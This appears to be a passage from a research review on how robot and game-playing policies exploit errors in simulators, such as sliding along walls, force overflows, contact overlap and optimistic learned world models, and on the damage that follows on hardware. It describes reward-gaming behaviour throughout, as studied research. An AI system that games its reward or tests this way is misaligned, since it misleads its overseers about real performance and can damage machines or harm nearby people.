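The results for the separate arrangements show a slight sign that training with sliding has a drawback. As the boxes became more of an obstacle, the average real score of the agents trained with sliding went from 0.63 in the easy room to 0.65 in the medium one and 0.55 in the hard one, while the other agents stayed at about 0.55. We would expect this pattern if the agents trained with sliding had learned to rely on contact, but each agent made only 15 real runs per arrangement.

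Sliding also raised the scores of agents that had not learned to exploit it. Five of the six agents trained without sliding scored higher in the simulator that allowed it, by as much as 0.27. Sliding helps any agent that touches a wall by accident, so scores drop when sliding is removed partly because the test is stricter.

The "disastrous" failure may refer to the robot stopping against an obstacle that it would have slid past in simulation. The paper does not report how many runs ended that way. Its appendix more cautiously hypothesizes that sliding leads to "difficulties in generalizing to the real robot". *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) repeats the stronger wording almost word for word, citing Kadian and colleagues. Both papers respond by switching sliding off, which is sensible whether or not the failures were disastrous.

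Bigazzi and colleagues, who also used a LoCoBot, report that agents trained with sliding "tend to get stuck" after deployment, but give no figures for those agents. Repaired simulators provide more detailed evidence of how these policies fail.

### Switching sliding off in the simulator

Monaci and colleagues came across the exploit while investigating a surprising result. In their task, the agent receives a photograph taken at the goal and has to find the place, stopping within a metre of it in at most 1,000 steps. A small network with no prior training in vision had apparently done almost as well as a much larger one that had been taught beforehand to compare images. The researchers found that the code for the small network had left sliding on, which is Habitat's default, while the code for the large one had turned it off. They trained both designs themselves under both settings, and then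 tested agents trained with sliding in a simulator without it. The success rates were as follows:

| Training and test | Small network | Network with pre-trained vision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Same frozen agent, tested without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Same agent after further training without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Trained and tested without sliding from the start | 31.7% | 81.7% |

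Both frozen agents lost about a third of their successes when they could no longer slide along walls. The small network still succeeded 54.6% of the time, far more than the 31.7% achieved by the same design trained without sliding, so training in the faulty simulator produced the better agent for the realistic task. For the network with pre-trained vision, training with sliding led to worse results than training without it, and further training did not quite make up the difference.

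Monaci and colleagues suggest that sliding made the task easier to learn. Without it, an untrained agent keeps getting stuck and seldom reaches the last few metres of a route, where it could see the goal, so it has little opportunity to learn what the photograph and the camera image have in common. They tested this by freezing the small network's vision system and training an extra layer to estimate the goal's location from its output. The estimate was correct to within two metres and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs if the agent had trained with sliding, and for 31.9% if it had not. The other network gained no such advantage because its vision system was already trained and did not change.

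The agents also failed in different ways. When the small network trained without sliding failed, it usually stopped too early and declared that it had reached the goal. After training with sliding, it mostly failed by running out of time. Most of these timeouts happened far from the goal, with the agent stuck, probably because it was trying to slide along an obstacle. The network with pre-trained vision failed similarly after training with sliding. In the terms used earlier, removing the exploit caused a partial loss of performance overall, largely through individual runs that ended in a harmless stop.

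The small network trained for another 100 million steps, a fifth of its original training, with sliding disabled, and learned to complete many of the runs in which it had been getting stuck. It did not develop a new exploit, although further training sometimes leads to one in games. A high score is hard to get here without doing the task, because success in this test means stopping within a metre of the goal.

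Retraining may help on hardware too. In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) further trained the steering of an agent that follows written directions, using a simulator that blocks movement into obstacles. They also added a component that chooses between possible paths. In simulation, collisions fell from 34 to 13 per 100 steps without lowering the success rate. On a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, the original agent reached its goal without touching anything in 33 of 60 runs, and the new one did so in 41 of 60. That difference could be due to chance, although the new agent did better in all three settings tested.

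### Pushing at the same spot

Agents of other designs also often get stuck when they cannot slide. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published agents, without further training, on 1,839 routes described in words. When they switched sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. The share of episodes in which an agent got stuck, meaning that at least five forward commands in a row barely moved it, rose from around 5% to between 43% and 71%. The study did not establish whether the agents' training had rewarded sliding, so some of the loss may be due to an ordinary mismatch between training and test conditions.

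In the movement logs, a stuck agent keeps repeating a forward command that has already failed at the same place and heading, and the command nearly always fails again. One agent issued 28,428 such repeated commands, and all of them ended in another collision. The worst agent averaged 300 blocked steps per episode, out of a maximum of 500. Because the policy is frozen, it is likely to choose the same action again if the camera view has not changed.

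The agents could still follow directions. Pham and colleagues added a simple guard that detects a blocked step, turns the agent towards free space, moves it forward once and returns control. This rule alone raised one agent's success rate from 50.5% to 57.6%, compared with 64.6% when sliding was allowed. A fuller version, which also checks the depth image for obstacles before each step, recovered between 49% and 81% of the success that five agents had lost, without changing their policies. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) used a similar escape routine for the same reason. A large part of the loss therefore came from the single habit of pushing against walls, which engineers could override from outside the policy. This is closer to misdirected ability than to lost ability.

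### A slow robot with a bump sensor

Pushing at a wall is harmless for a LoCoBot, which moves slowly and is safe when it stands still. In tests by Bigazzi and colleagues, people driving the robot by remote control took 124 seconds to cover a 3.8-metre route, or about 3 centimetres per second including pauses. Kadian and colleagues also used bump sensors to stop the robot, cardboard boxes as obstacles, and a person to watch it.

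Under those conditions, the sliding exploit led to partial loss of performance and harmless stops. None of these studies reports damage, but none set out to measure it. Kadian and colleagues set their limit of 40 collisions because they thought repeated collisions might harm the robot. Several of the agents that Pham and colleagues tested would have exceeded that limit in an average episode. Habitat doesn't model the force of a collision and records only that it shortened a movement.

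Removing the exploit does not eliminate collisions. Bigazzi and colleagues trained their final agent with sliding disabled and ran it 50 times in an office, sometimes with people sitting or standing there. It reached the goal in 60% of runs and bumped into something in 60% of runs. Only 14% of runs ended with the robot stuck or out of steps, so most bumps caused nothing worse than a delay.

The same behavior could do more harm on a faster or heavier machine, which would hit the wall with more energy before any sensor could stop it. Legged robots can also fall over. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved existing navigation agents from Habitat to a simulator with realistic physics and robot bodies, and the agents' success rate dropped by about a third (*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*). Collisions, poor lighting and changes in camera height all contributed to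 the drop. The researchers had to record how often robots fell over as well as how often they got stuck.

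## Exploits of force, contact and motors, and the damage they can do

Sliding along simulated walls can help a robot at any speed, so a slow robot can learn to do it and later push harmlessly against a real wall. Other simulator errors increase reward only at extremes of force, speed or impact, so a policy has to drive the machine to those extremes to exploit them. On real hardware the error and its reward disappear, but the policy still applies the force.

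### An overflow that hid the braking force

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the cables that stop aircraft landing on an aircraft carrier. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Feldt co-authored, describes the experiment. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the braking pressure on the drums. Programs scored higher when they put less mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

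The fault was in how the simulator calculated the force when the hook caught the cable. Computers store numbers in a limited space, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero. The evolved programs created a force so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress, and so a perfect score. The overflow presumably affected only the stress figures, since the simulated aircraft still stopped.

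This exploit works only with a large braking force. Let M be the smallest force that rolls over to zero in the simulator. As braking force increases toward M, the score gets worse, as it should, until it is terrible just below M and then jumps to perfect at M. A training method that improved a gently braking program in small steps would probably never have found the error, but an evolutionary search can make large jumps.

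Lehman and colleagues don't give the value of M, but an invented one illustrates the scale. Suppose the simulator stored the force in kilonewtons as a 16-bit whole number, which rolls over at 65,536. A force of that size would decelerate a 10-tonne aircraft at about 670 times the acceleration due to gravity (670 g). An aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second and slows evenly to a stop over 100 metres decelerates at 2.5 g.

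No real brake could produce 670 g, but the software would command all the pressure the drums could supply from the moment the hook caught. This would throw the pilot against the harness and, if the brakes were strong enough, break the hook, the cable or the airframe. If the hook or cable broke, the aircraft might go off the end of the deck too slowly to fly. Feldt found the bug in simulation.

A collision penalty has no effect if the simulator misses the collision. Feldt's overflow error was worse, because it turned the score's penalty on force into an incentive to use as much force as possible.

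### Four common errors in simulated physics

Feldt's overflow was a programming mistake. More often, engineers knowingly simplify the physics because the full version is too slow to compute or too hard to measure. Four simplifications are especially relevant to damage:

| What the simulator gets wrong | What a policy can learn | What the real machine does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects can overlap | To force parts through each other, or to bounce off the overlap | Presses or hammers on a solid surface | Slipping or jamming at low force, breakage at high force |
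| Motors deliver any torque requested and never heat up | To use sudden or sustained effort | Moves too weakly, or overheats | A fall or a shutdown |
| Measurements and commands arrive instantly | To make very strong, fast corrections | Corrects too late and overshoots | Oscillation, sometimes followed by a fall |
| Parts never wear out or break | To accept hard impacts | Loosens its joints and damages its gears | Gradual decline, then breakage |

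### Contact between solid objects

A simulator calculates motion in small time steps. If one object moves into another during a step, the software pushes them apart, which can add energy that has no physical source. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and during the longer steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the software detected the contact. The ground then pushed the cells out, and the robots moved quickly across it by vibrating. Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures knocked the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air.

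Both tricks depend on violent, repeated contact. A real robot that tried them would probably shake on the spot or beat its limbs together. The creatures existed only in simulation, so nobody has observed the result.

Assembly robots provide evidence from hardware. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of about half a millimetre. They found that some overlap between simulated parts is unavoidable at that scale, and that a policy can exploit it. They therefore measured the maximum overlap depth, d, in each episode and left the episode out of the policy update if d exceeded 1 millimetre. Otherwise they multiplied the return by 1 − tanh(d/ε), where ε sets the scale, so deeper overlaps earned less.

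With both corrections, the policies inserted the peg in about 85% to 88% of simulated attempts. With one correction or none, they never exceeded 40%, even when Tang and colleagues counted every insertion as a success, however deep the overlap. If the uncorrected policies had learned to gain reward by pushing pegs through solid walls, they should have scored well by that count. In this task, overlap seems to have disrupted learning more than it rewarded exploiting the error. The complete system succeeded in 83% to 99% of attempts on real parts, depending on the task.

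If a policy learned to push a peg through the side of a hole, the harm on a real machine would depend largely on the arm's low-level controller. The controller Tang and colleagues used acts like a spring that pulls the hand towards a target. If the target is 1 centimetre inside a solid wall, a spring of 300 newtons per metre presses with 3 newtons, about the weight of 300 grams. A spring ten times as stiff presses with 30 newtons. *FORGE* (2024), a later study of assembly, notes that nothing in the IndustReal policies' training taught them to avoid excessive force. Their soft springs kept the force to at most 3 newtons in simulation. In *FORGE*'s tests of these methods on the delicate task of threading a nut, parts slipped and threads failed to align. A soft controller would limit the damage from an exploit, though these failures need not have come from one.

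Simulators also disagree with one another most visibly about contact. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Collins and colleagues in which the error in an object's simulated position and orientation was almost three times as large with one contact solver as with another. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which studies a dexterous robot hand, attributes such errors to simplified shapes and the assumption that objects are perfectly rigid. One response is to withhold the unreliable part of the simulation from the policy. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), the simulator's estimates of sideways force on the fingertip sensors were poor, so the policy received only the force perpendicular to the surface.

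### Ideal motors

An ideal motor delivers whatever torque the policy requests, indefinitely. A real motor has a maximum torque, and it produces heat roughly in proportion to the square of the torque, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. If a simulator doesn't track temperature, a policy can sustain high torque without the motor overheating.

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated their robots' motors as ideal, except for a few measured properties such as maximum torque and friction. The robots were humanoids, 51 centimetres tall and 3.5 kilograms in weight, that played one-on-one soccer. The robots' behaviour was very sensitive to the battery's charge, which limited play to 5 to 10 minutes per charge.

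Overheating often stops the robot. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), one trial of a humanoid stacking boxes ended when hot motors forced a reset. If the robot is a walking biped, the motors' heat protection can make it fall. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) recommends simulating this protection and the motors' operating limits during training, which would let a policy learn to stay within them.

*ASAP* (2025) reports that the stress of agile whole-body movements overheated motors and left two Unitree G1 humanoids "broken to some extent" during data collection. This shows that a policy can damage a robot when its training ignores the strain on the hardware. It isn't evidence that the policies had exploited the simulator, because the researchers wanted those movements.

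### Missing delay

A real robot acts on slightly old information, because sensors, computers and motors all take time. Suppose a joint is a distance x from its target, and the policy corrects the error at a rate proportional to the last measurement it received:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

Here k is the strength of the correction and τ is the delay. Without a delay, a larger k always brings the joint to its target faster, so training favors raising it. With a delay, the joint settles smoothly only if kτ is at most about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots and swings back and forth before settling. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last.

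With a delay of 30 milliseconds, a k of 10 per second is safe and a k of 40 makes the joint wobble. At 100, the swings grow until the motor reaches its limits. Training without the delay may still have led to a k of 100 because that value gave slightly more reward. It would shake the real robot's joint, heat the motor and perhaps knock the robot over. As in Feldt's simulation, the missing physics allows the most reward at an extreme, but here training can reach that extreme in small steps.

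Haarnoja and colleagues added random delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds during training. They also varied friction, joint angles, sensor positions and the robot's load, and pushed the simulated robot at random. Agents trained without any of these variations fell over every one or two steps on the real robot. The lack of simulated delays may have contributed to the falls, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of leaving out the other variations.

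Wong and colleagues summarise a study by Kataoka and colleagues in which policies for a real assembly task succeeded half the time if training had included noise and interpolation to represent the motors' timing, and never without them. Engineers can also measure a delay directly. *Beyond Binary* used a camera to time how long a touch took to reach the policy, and added that delay to the simulator.

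### Missing wear and the broken knees

Haarnoja and colleagues trained their soccer policy for two billion steps, equivalent to 580 days of continuous play, across many simulated robots whose joints never wore out. The real robots deteriorated quickly as their hips came loose and their joint sensors lost calibration, and they needed regular maintenance. Aljalbout and colleagues list vibration and instability among the usual signs of unmodelled wear.

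The knees failed more abruptly, with gears breaking under the stress of energetic gaits and kicks when a foot hit the ground or the ball. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton-metres at the knee, accumulated over time. Policies also tended to lean forward, which made the simulated gait faster but often made the real robot lose its balance and fall, so they added a reward for keeping the body within 11.5 degrees of upright. Policies trained with both changes "rarely broke knee gears".

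Haarnoja and colleagues do not call the knee damage an exploit, and it fits the definition only loosely. A hard kick moves a real ball as well as a simulated one, so the policy did not earn its reward through false physics. The simulator simply did not model the damage to the knee. Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by how researchers repair them, which would make this one a reward problem. The forward lean is closer to an exploit, because some of the reward for leaning depended on the simulated robot staying upright where the real one fell.

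The knee penalty worked because the simulator calculated the forces on the knee, even though those forces couldn't break the simulated robot. The robots were still fast with the penalty. The final policy walked at 0.57 metres per second on the real robot, compared with 0.20 for a hand-written controller. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it scored in 29 of 50 real attempts and 35 of 50 simulated ones.

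These robots were also small. A 3.5-kilogram robot releases about 9 joules when its centre of mass drops 25 centimetres, while a 70-kilogram humanoid releases nearly 700 when its centre of mass drops a metre. A flaw in a policy that breaks a gear in the small robot could injure someone standing next to the large one.

### A fast gait that fell at the starting line

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe a hardware failure that they attribute to exploiting the simulation. They asked the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions that would make a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run at 2 metres per second. One set of instructions also asked for safe behaviour, such as a steady, level body, smooth leg movements and joints kept within their limits. GPT-4 wrote a reward that multiplied the speed and safety terms together, so a policy could not compensate for bad posture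 by running faster. The other set mentioned only speed, and the resulting reward had a speed term and small penalties for jerky actions and for rotating the body.

Neither version used domain randomisation. The average speeds, in metres per second, were as follows:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and safety | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Speed only | 1.83 | 0.00 |

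In simulation, the speed-only policy ran with three feet and a hip dragging along the ground. This exploit raised its simulated speed by about 8%. On the real track, the robot fell on its face at the starting line.

The two rewards differ in several terms, so the comparison doesn't identify which simulator error the dragging gait exploited. Errors in contact and friction are the most likely candidates, because a body part that slides freely in simulation can catch on a real floor. The robot fell, but its body is only about a third of a metre off the ground.

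Other policies in the study behaved more violently. Ma and colleagues kept the safe reward for these but asked GPT-4 to choose the ranges for domain randomisation, either with no guidance or within very wide limits. The wide limits allowed gravity to change by up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction, enough to cancel or double it. In each test, 15 of the 16 policies were "jerky and dangerous" on the real robot, and many immediately triggered a safety mechanism that cut power to the motors. Simulated training with these ranges had gone badly from the start, so poor training explains the behaviour better than an exploit does.

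### Drones that crash without an exploit

A policy can also operate a machine near its limits, and occasionally crash it, without exploiting a simulator error. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small quadrotor in simulation to fly through a gap of 20 by 60 centimetres. The drone is 38 centimetres wide and 10 tall, so it must tilt to match the gap, with only 5 centimetres to spare above and below. For the steepest gaps, the policy rolled the drone at 6 radians per second, the maximum the researchers allowed.

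The drone got through in 29 of 30 attempts when the gap was rolled sideways by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles. Gaps pitched forwards or backwards, for which the researchers trained another policy, were harder. The drone got through in all 15 attempts at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 and 11 of 15 at 60. In most of the failures, the upper part of the drone hit the frame. Wu and colleagues explain that the drone doesn't measure its speed directly and can lose sight of the gap just before reaching it.

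The simulated and real flights followed similar paths, and the differences did not build up. The policy's success in simulation therefore did not depend on false physics. The drone crashed because its margin was 5 centimetres, which left little room for even a small error. In an open field, the same error would have put it slightly off course.

Ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the real drone made the crashes more frequent. Wu and colleagues trained a policy with full information and then used it to teach a second one that relied on the camera. When they trained the second policy without random pushes, or without variations in the drone's response, its success rate dropped considerably at steep angles. The drone drifted sideways into the long edges of the gap or lost height and hit the short ones. Varying the delay made little difference, probably because this drone responds within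 about 20 milliseconds.

*Physical AI* recommends sending the same sequence of commands to the simulator and the real machine and comparing the results, which could help to separate these cases. If a policy relies on an exploit, the results should diverge where the simulated policy earns its extra reward. The dragging quadruped, for example, should slide forward in the simulator and catch on the real floor. A drone that crashes because of its narrow margin should follow nearly the same path in both.

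### How test conditions and selective reporting distort the record

The damage in these studies was to robots, and none of the studies reports an injury or a serious accident caused by a simulator exploit. Aljalbout and colleagues warn of harm to the robot's surroundings and people nearby as well as to the robot, but only as a general caution. Research papers are weak evidence on this point because an injury in a factory would more likely appear in an accident investigation, and the investigator would discover the exploit only by examining the policy's training.

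Researchers also arrange their tests so that failures do little damage. To avoid frequent hardware damage, Wu and colleagues flew a real drone in an empty space in some experiments, gave it artificial images of a gap, and used its recorded path to work out whether it would have crashed. Ma and colleagues strapped the quadruped loosely to a person while it balanced on a yoga ball. Haarnoja and colleagues laid rubber tiles. Because they were testing many prototype policies, they also put bumpers on the robots' chests and backs and replaced metal forearms that sometimes snagged on the robots' own cables.

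Limits on force and power have a similar effect on the results. When the quadruped's safety mechanism cut the power, Ma and colleagues recorded a speed and distance of 0, the same as for the policy that fell on its face. Nobody knows what the legs would have done if the power had stayed on.

The damage a policy does also depends on how the robot is built. *Berkeley Humanoid* describes a robot deliberately built to be light and to survive falls. In 38 recorded falls on surfaces that included concrete pavements and unpaved roads, the only hardware failures were two caused by loose screws and glue. After most falls the robot was walking again within five seconds. A count of damaged machines would make its policies look safer than the same policies on a more fragile robot.

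Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance and fix the bug, so most such stories are never published and spread only by word of mouth. For their own collection, they called for anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. They wanted surprising and entertaining stories, which favours spectacular exploits over dull ones. Published collections may therefore exaggerate how bizarre exploits usually are, while papers about successful robots understate how often policies break things.

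Some biases may overstate the harm. Laboratories test rough prototypes that a careful company would never sell, so they may break more robots per policy than commercial users do. The most extreme exploits may also be the easiest to catch before deployment. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good, and anyone watching Sims's creatures leap into the air could see that something was wrong. An exploit that makes a robot 8% faster, or a kick that slowly ruins a knee, is harder to notice in simulation.

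To estimate how often exploits cause damage, researchers would need to report how many policies they ran, how each run ended and what caused each failure. *Humanoid Hanoi* does part of this by listing nine failures. Six began with errors in perception or positioning, and in the other three the robot flipped or kicked a box. Those causes are specific enough to fix, but finding out whether training had rewarded the clumsy movements would take a further test in the simulator.

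## Policies trained inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts a system's next state in place of a physics engine. People wrote the physics of the simulators discussed so far, so when a policy exploited an error, they could look for the bug or simplification behind it. A learned simulator can learn from recordings of a real machine, including effects that nobody knows how to write down. But its predictions are reliable only near its training data, and a policy trained in it can earn reward by leaving that region.

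### How a network stands in for physics

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, built a learned simulator for several robots, including the ANYmal D, a four-legged machine of about 57 kilograms. The network describes the ANYmal's state with 45 numbers: how fast the body is moving and turning, which way is down, and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. From the last 32 states and commands, it predicts the state one fiftieth of a second later. To predict further ahead, the software treats that prediction as a measurement, gets the next command from the policy, and predicts again. Each policy update uses 100 such steps, or two seconds of motion, for 4,096 simulated robots at once. Researchers call this motion "imagined" because only the network produces it.

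An error in one prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network on its own predictions, eight steps at a time. A more common method, teacher forcing, gives the network the true previous state at every step of training. Singh, who audited this simulator in 2026, trained networks both ways. The teacher-forced networks were about 10% more accurate one step ahead, but after two seconds their predicted joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 for the others. Over the same two seconds, a small error grew about 3.4-fold in networks trained to predict a single step but shrank by more than half in those trained on eight of their own steps.

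Those tests replayed recorded commands, so the robot stayed in the kind of motion the network had learned from. In training, the policy chooses the commands. If the network predicts too good a result for some unusual way of moving, training pushes the policy towards it. Trying the movement on a real robot would give a worse result, and retraining the network on that result would correct the error. In the learned simulator, the same network supplies the result, so the error remains. The further the policy moves from the recorded motion, the less data the network had to learn from, and the more errors the policy can exploit. Under the theorem that almost any wrong model ranks some policies in the wrong order, the reversals could be trivial, but training here tends to produce large ones.

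### The monsters that never fired

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example from the video game Doom. The player stands at one end of a room and dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from the other end. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a small policy, with 1,088 parameters, that survived as long as possible in the game simulated by the networks.

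In their first experiments, the policy found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving in certain ways, though those movements do nothing to a fireball in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy received the simulator's internal memory as an input, as if a human player could read the game's memory while playing. This access made it easier for the policy to find movements that disrupted the simulator's predictions.

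The network's output was a set of possible next states with a probability for each, and the software drew one at random. A setting called the temperature controls this draw. Low temperatures favour the likeliest outcome, and high ones give more weight to unlikely outcomes. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and ran each, frozen, in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
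|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player that moved at random survived for 210 ± 108 steps. The two policies with nearly perfect scores in the learned simulator survived for less than six seconds in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber describe this as worse than random, but the gap is small compared with the variation between games.

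At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Firing was presumably a less likely outcome at any given moment, so the simulator never sampled it. Almost any policy would have earned a near-perfect score, so training did not favor policies that dodged. This problem differs from the vanishing fireballs, which a policy could exploit only by moving in a particular way.

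A noisier simulator helps with both problems. The monsters fire again, so the policy has to learn to dodge. A trick that depends on an exact response from the network works less often when responses are partly random, so it adds less to the average score. Domain randomisation works on the same principle. The imagined fireballs also flew more erratically than real ones, so a policy that could dodge them had some margin in the real game. The policy trained at 1.15 survived longer there than in the simulator. At 1.30, the imagined game was too hard for the policy to learn as much.

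Scores in the learned simulator fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber couldn't tell from them that 1.15 was the best setting. They had to test the policies in the real game. Testing a bad policy is harmless in Doom, but on a robot it may cause a crash.

### More than twenty failures on the way to a good policy

One remedy is to keep collecting data while the policy learns. In Li and colleagues' system, the policy practises in the learned simulator and then controls a robot for a while, and the simulator's network trains on the resulting data. Instead of hardware, they used a single robot simulated by a conventional physics engine, with physics that differed from the network's earlier training data.

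At first, the network's predicted rewards were higher than those from the physics engine, because the policy exploited small errors that made the predictions too optimistic. When the policy then controlled the robot, it was overconfident and caused more than 20 collisions on average during online learning. These failures provided the missing data, and the predicted and actual rewards moved closer together.

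The policies then ran without further training on a real ANYmal D and a real Unitree G1 humanoid, where they followed speed commands and recovered from unexpected knocks. They scored 0.90 for following commands on real hardware, the same as a policy trained the usual way in a physics simulator. Continued learning therefore removed the exploits, but the policies learned the corrections from crashes. Li and colleagues did not run this stage on hardware, citing the risk to the robot. A real robot would also need a way to get back up after each failure, which is hard for machines of this size.

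### Charging the policy for uncertainty

If nobody can collect more data, the network's errors stay uncorrected. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, tried to keep the policy away from them. They gave the network five output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. The heads tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where they are scarce. Training subtracts the disagreement from the reward:

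r̃ = r − λu.

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is the disagreement between the heads, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. An exploit in a poorly known region now raises the policy's score only if the reward it adds exceeds the penalty.

On the real ANYmal and G1 robots, the frozen policies failed dangerously when λ was too low and harmlessly when it was too high. At λ = 0.2, the policies had high imagined rewards, but the robots walked unsteadily and collided frequently. At 2.0, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. At 1.0, they walked well. Li and colleagues illustrate these failures but do not count them, and they report no damage.

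In simulated tests, the consequences also depended on the robot. Policies trained without the penalty did reasonably well on an arm reaching towards a target if the data covered enough situations, but they led to collisions and falls on legged robots.

The simulator could also have protected the policy with randomness, as in Doom, because each head predicts how noisy its own output should be. Singh found that training drives this noise towards zero. The network learns by comparing the true value y with a random draw from its prediction, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected squared error is

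(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest when σ is zero, however unpredictable the robot is. In the network that Li and colleagues released, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error one step ahead. The simulator is therefore almost deterministic, the kind that Ha and Schmidhuber found easiest to exploit, and the policy's main protection is the disagreement penalty.

### High imagined returns and constant falls

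Singh, an independent researcher, finished the audit's main robot study in November 2026. Li and colleagues had released their code, one trained network and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that it matched the released one exactly, and then trained policies inside various simulators. Singh ran the frozen policies in a hand-built physics model of the ANYmal D to see how they behaved without the learned simulator's errors. Li and colleagues' released policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so walking was possible in that model. The study covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground, and none of it ran on hardware.

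Singh first compared the released network with three rebuilt ones, each trained on the short recording. A policy trained in the released network had an imagined return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of its test episodes. Policies trained in the rebuilt networks had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and they fell in all 80 test episodes. The returns are not quite comparable, because the rebuilt networks had a single head and could not apply the disagreement penalty. But selecting the policy with the highest imagined return would have meant selecting one that always fell.

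A 57-kilogram robot whose body drops 40 centimetres releases about 220 joules. The physics model doesn't simulate breakage, so the study shows how often the robot would fall but not what the falls would damage.

### A recording without a single fall

None of the 10,000 recorded steps includes a fall, because a competent policy was controlling the robot. If that policy fell about as often as the released one, which fell once in 80 episodes, a recording of ten episodes would include a fall only about one time in eight. A second network predicts when an episode ends, and in imagination the robot has fallen only if this network predicts it, but the network had no examples of falls to learn from.

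In the three rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds at most 12% of the time. A policy could therefore stagger in any way that earned reward, and the simulator would almost never end the episode.

The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded ones as those of the released policy. Exploitation explains only some of this distance, since training required walking speeds and turning rates that the recording barely covered. Only 12.8% of the requested velocities were close to a recorded one. Singh calls the result model exploitation, and the high imagined returns support that reading, but some of the falls probably came from ordinary mismatch rather than exploitation.

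Real recordings can also lack risky behaviour, because engineers try not to let expensive robots fall. Li and colleagues trained simulators on a million steps with different proportions of real data, and scored the resulting policies on the real ANYmal robot. The score rose from 0.82 with no real data to 0.91 with 20%, but dropped to 0.59 with 60%, when the robot also failed more often. They attribute the drop to the lack of risky behaviour, including failures, in the real data. Conventional simulation was still useful because a robot could fall in it safely.

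Policies still did not walk when trained in a simulator built on data that included falls. Singh generated 6 million steps of this data in the physics model, a quarter of them from earlier policies that often fell and many others from random or very noisy motion. Singh traced part of the problem to other mistakes, including a badly scaled training loss and far too little training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the lack of falls in the earlier data had mattered.

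### The worst simulators produced policies that stood still

For a larger comparison, Singh damaged copies of the released network by rounding its weights or removing parts of it, and trained two policies in each version. The table shows prediction error after two seconds. Predicting that the robot stays as it is would give an error of 0.80. The walking score is Singh's command-tracking score, on which standing still gets 0.069.

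| Version of the released network | Prediction error | Episodes with a fall | Average walking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 37% | 0.59 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 0.40 | 39% | 0.61 |
| 10% of weights removed | 0.52 | 38% | 0.39 |
| 20% of weights removed | 1.32 | 19% | 0.06 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 1.21 | 52% | 0.06 |
| 30% of weights removed | 1.05 | 54% | 0.03 |
| A quarter of the recurrent units removed | 1.12 | 56% | 0.03 |
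| Half the weights removed | 7.56 | 0% | 0.07 |
| Half the recurrent units removed | 5.17 | 0% | 0.07 |

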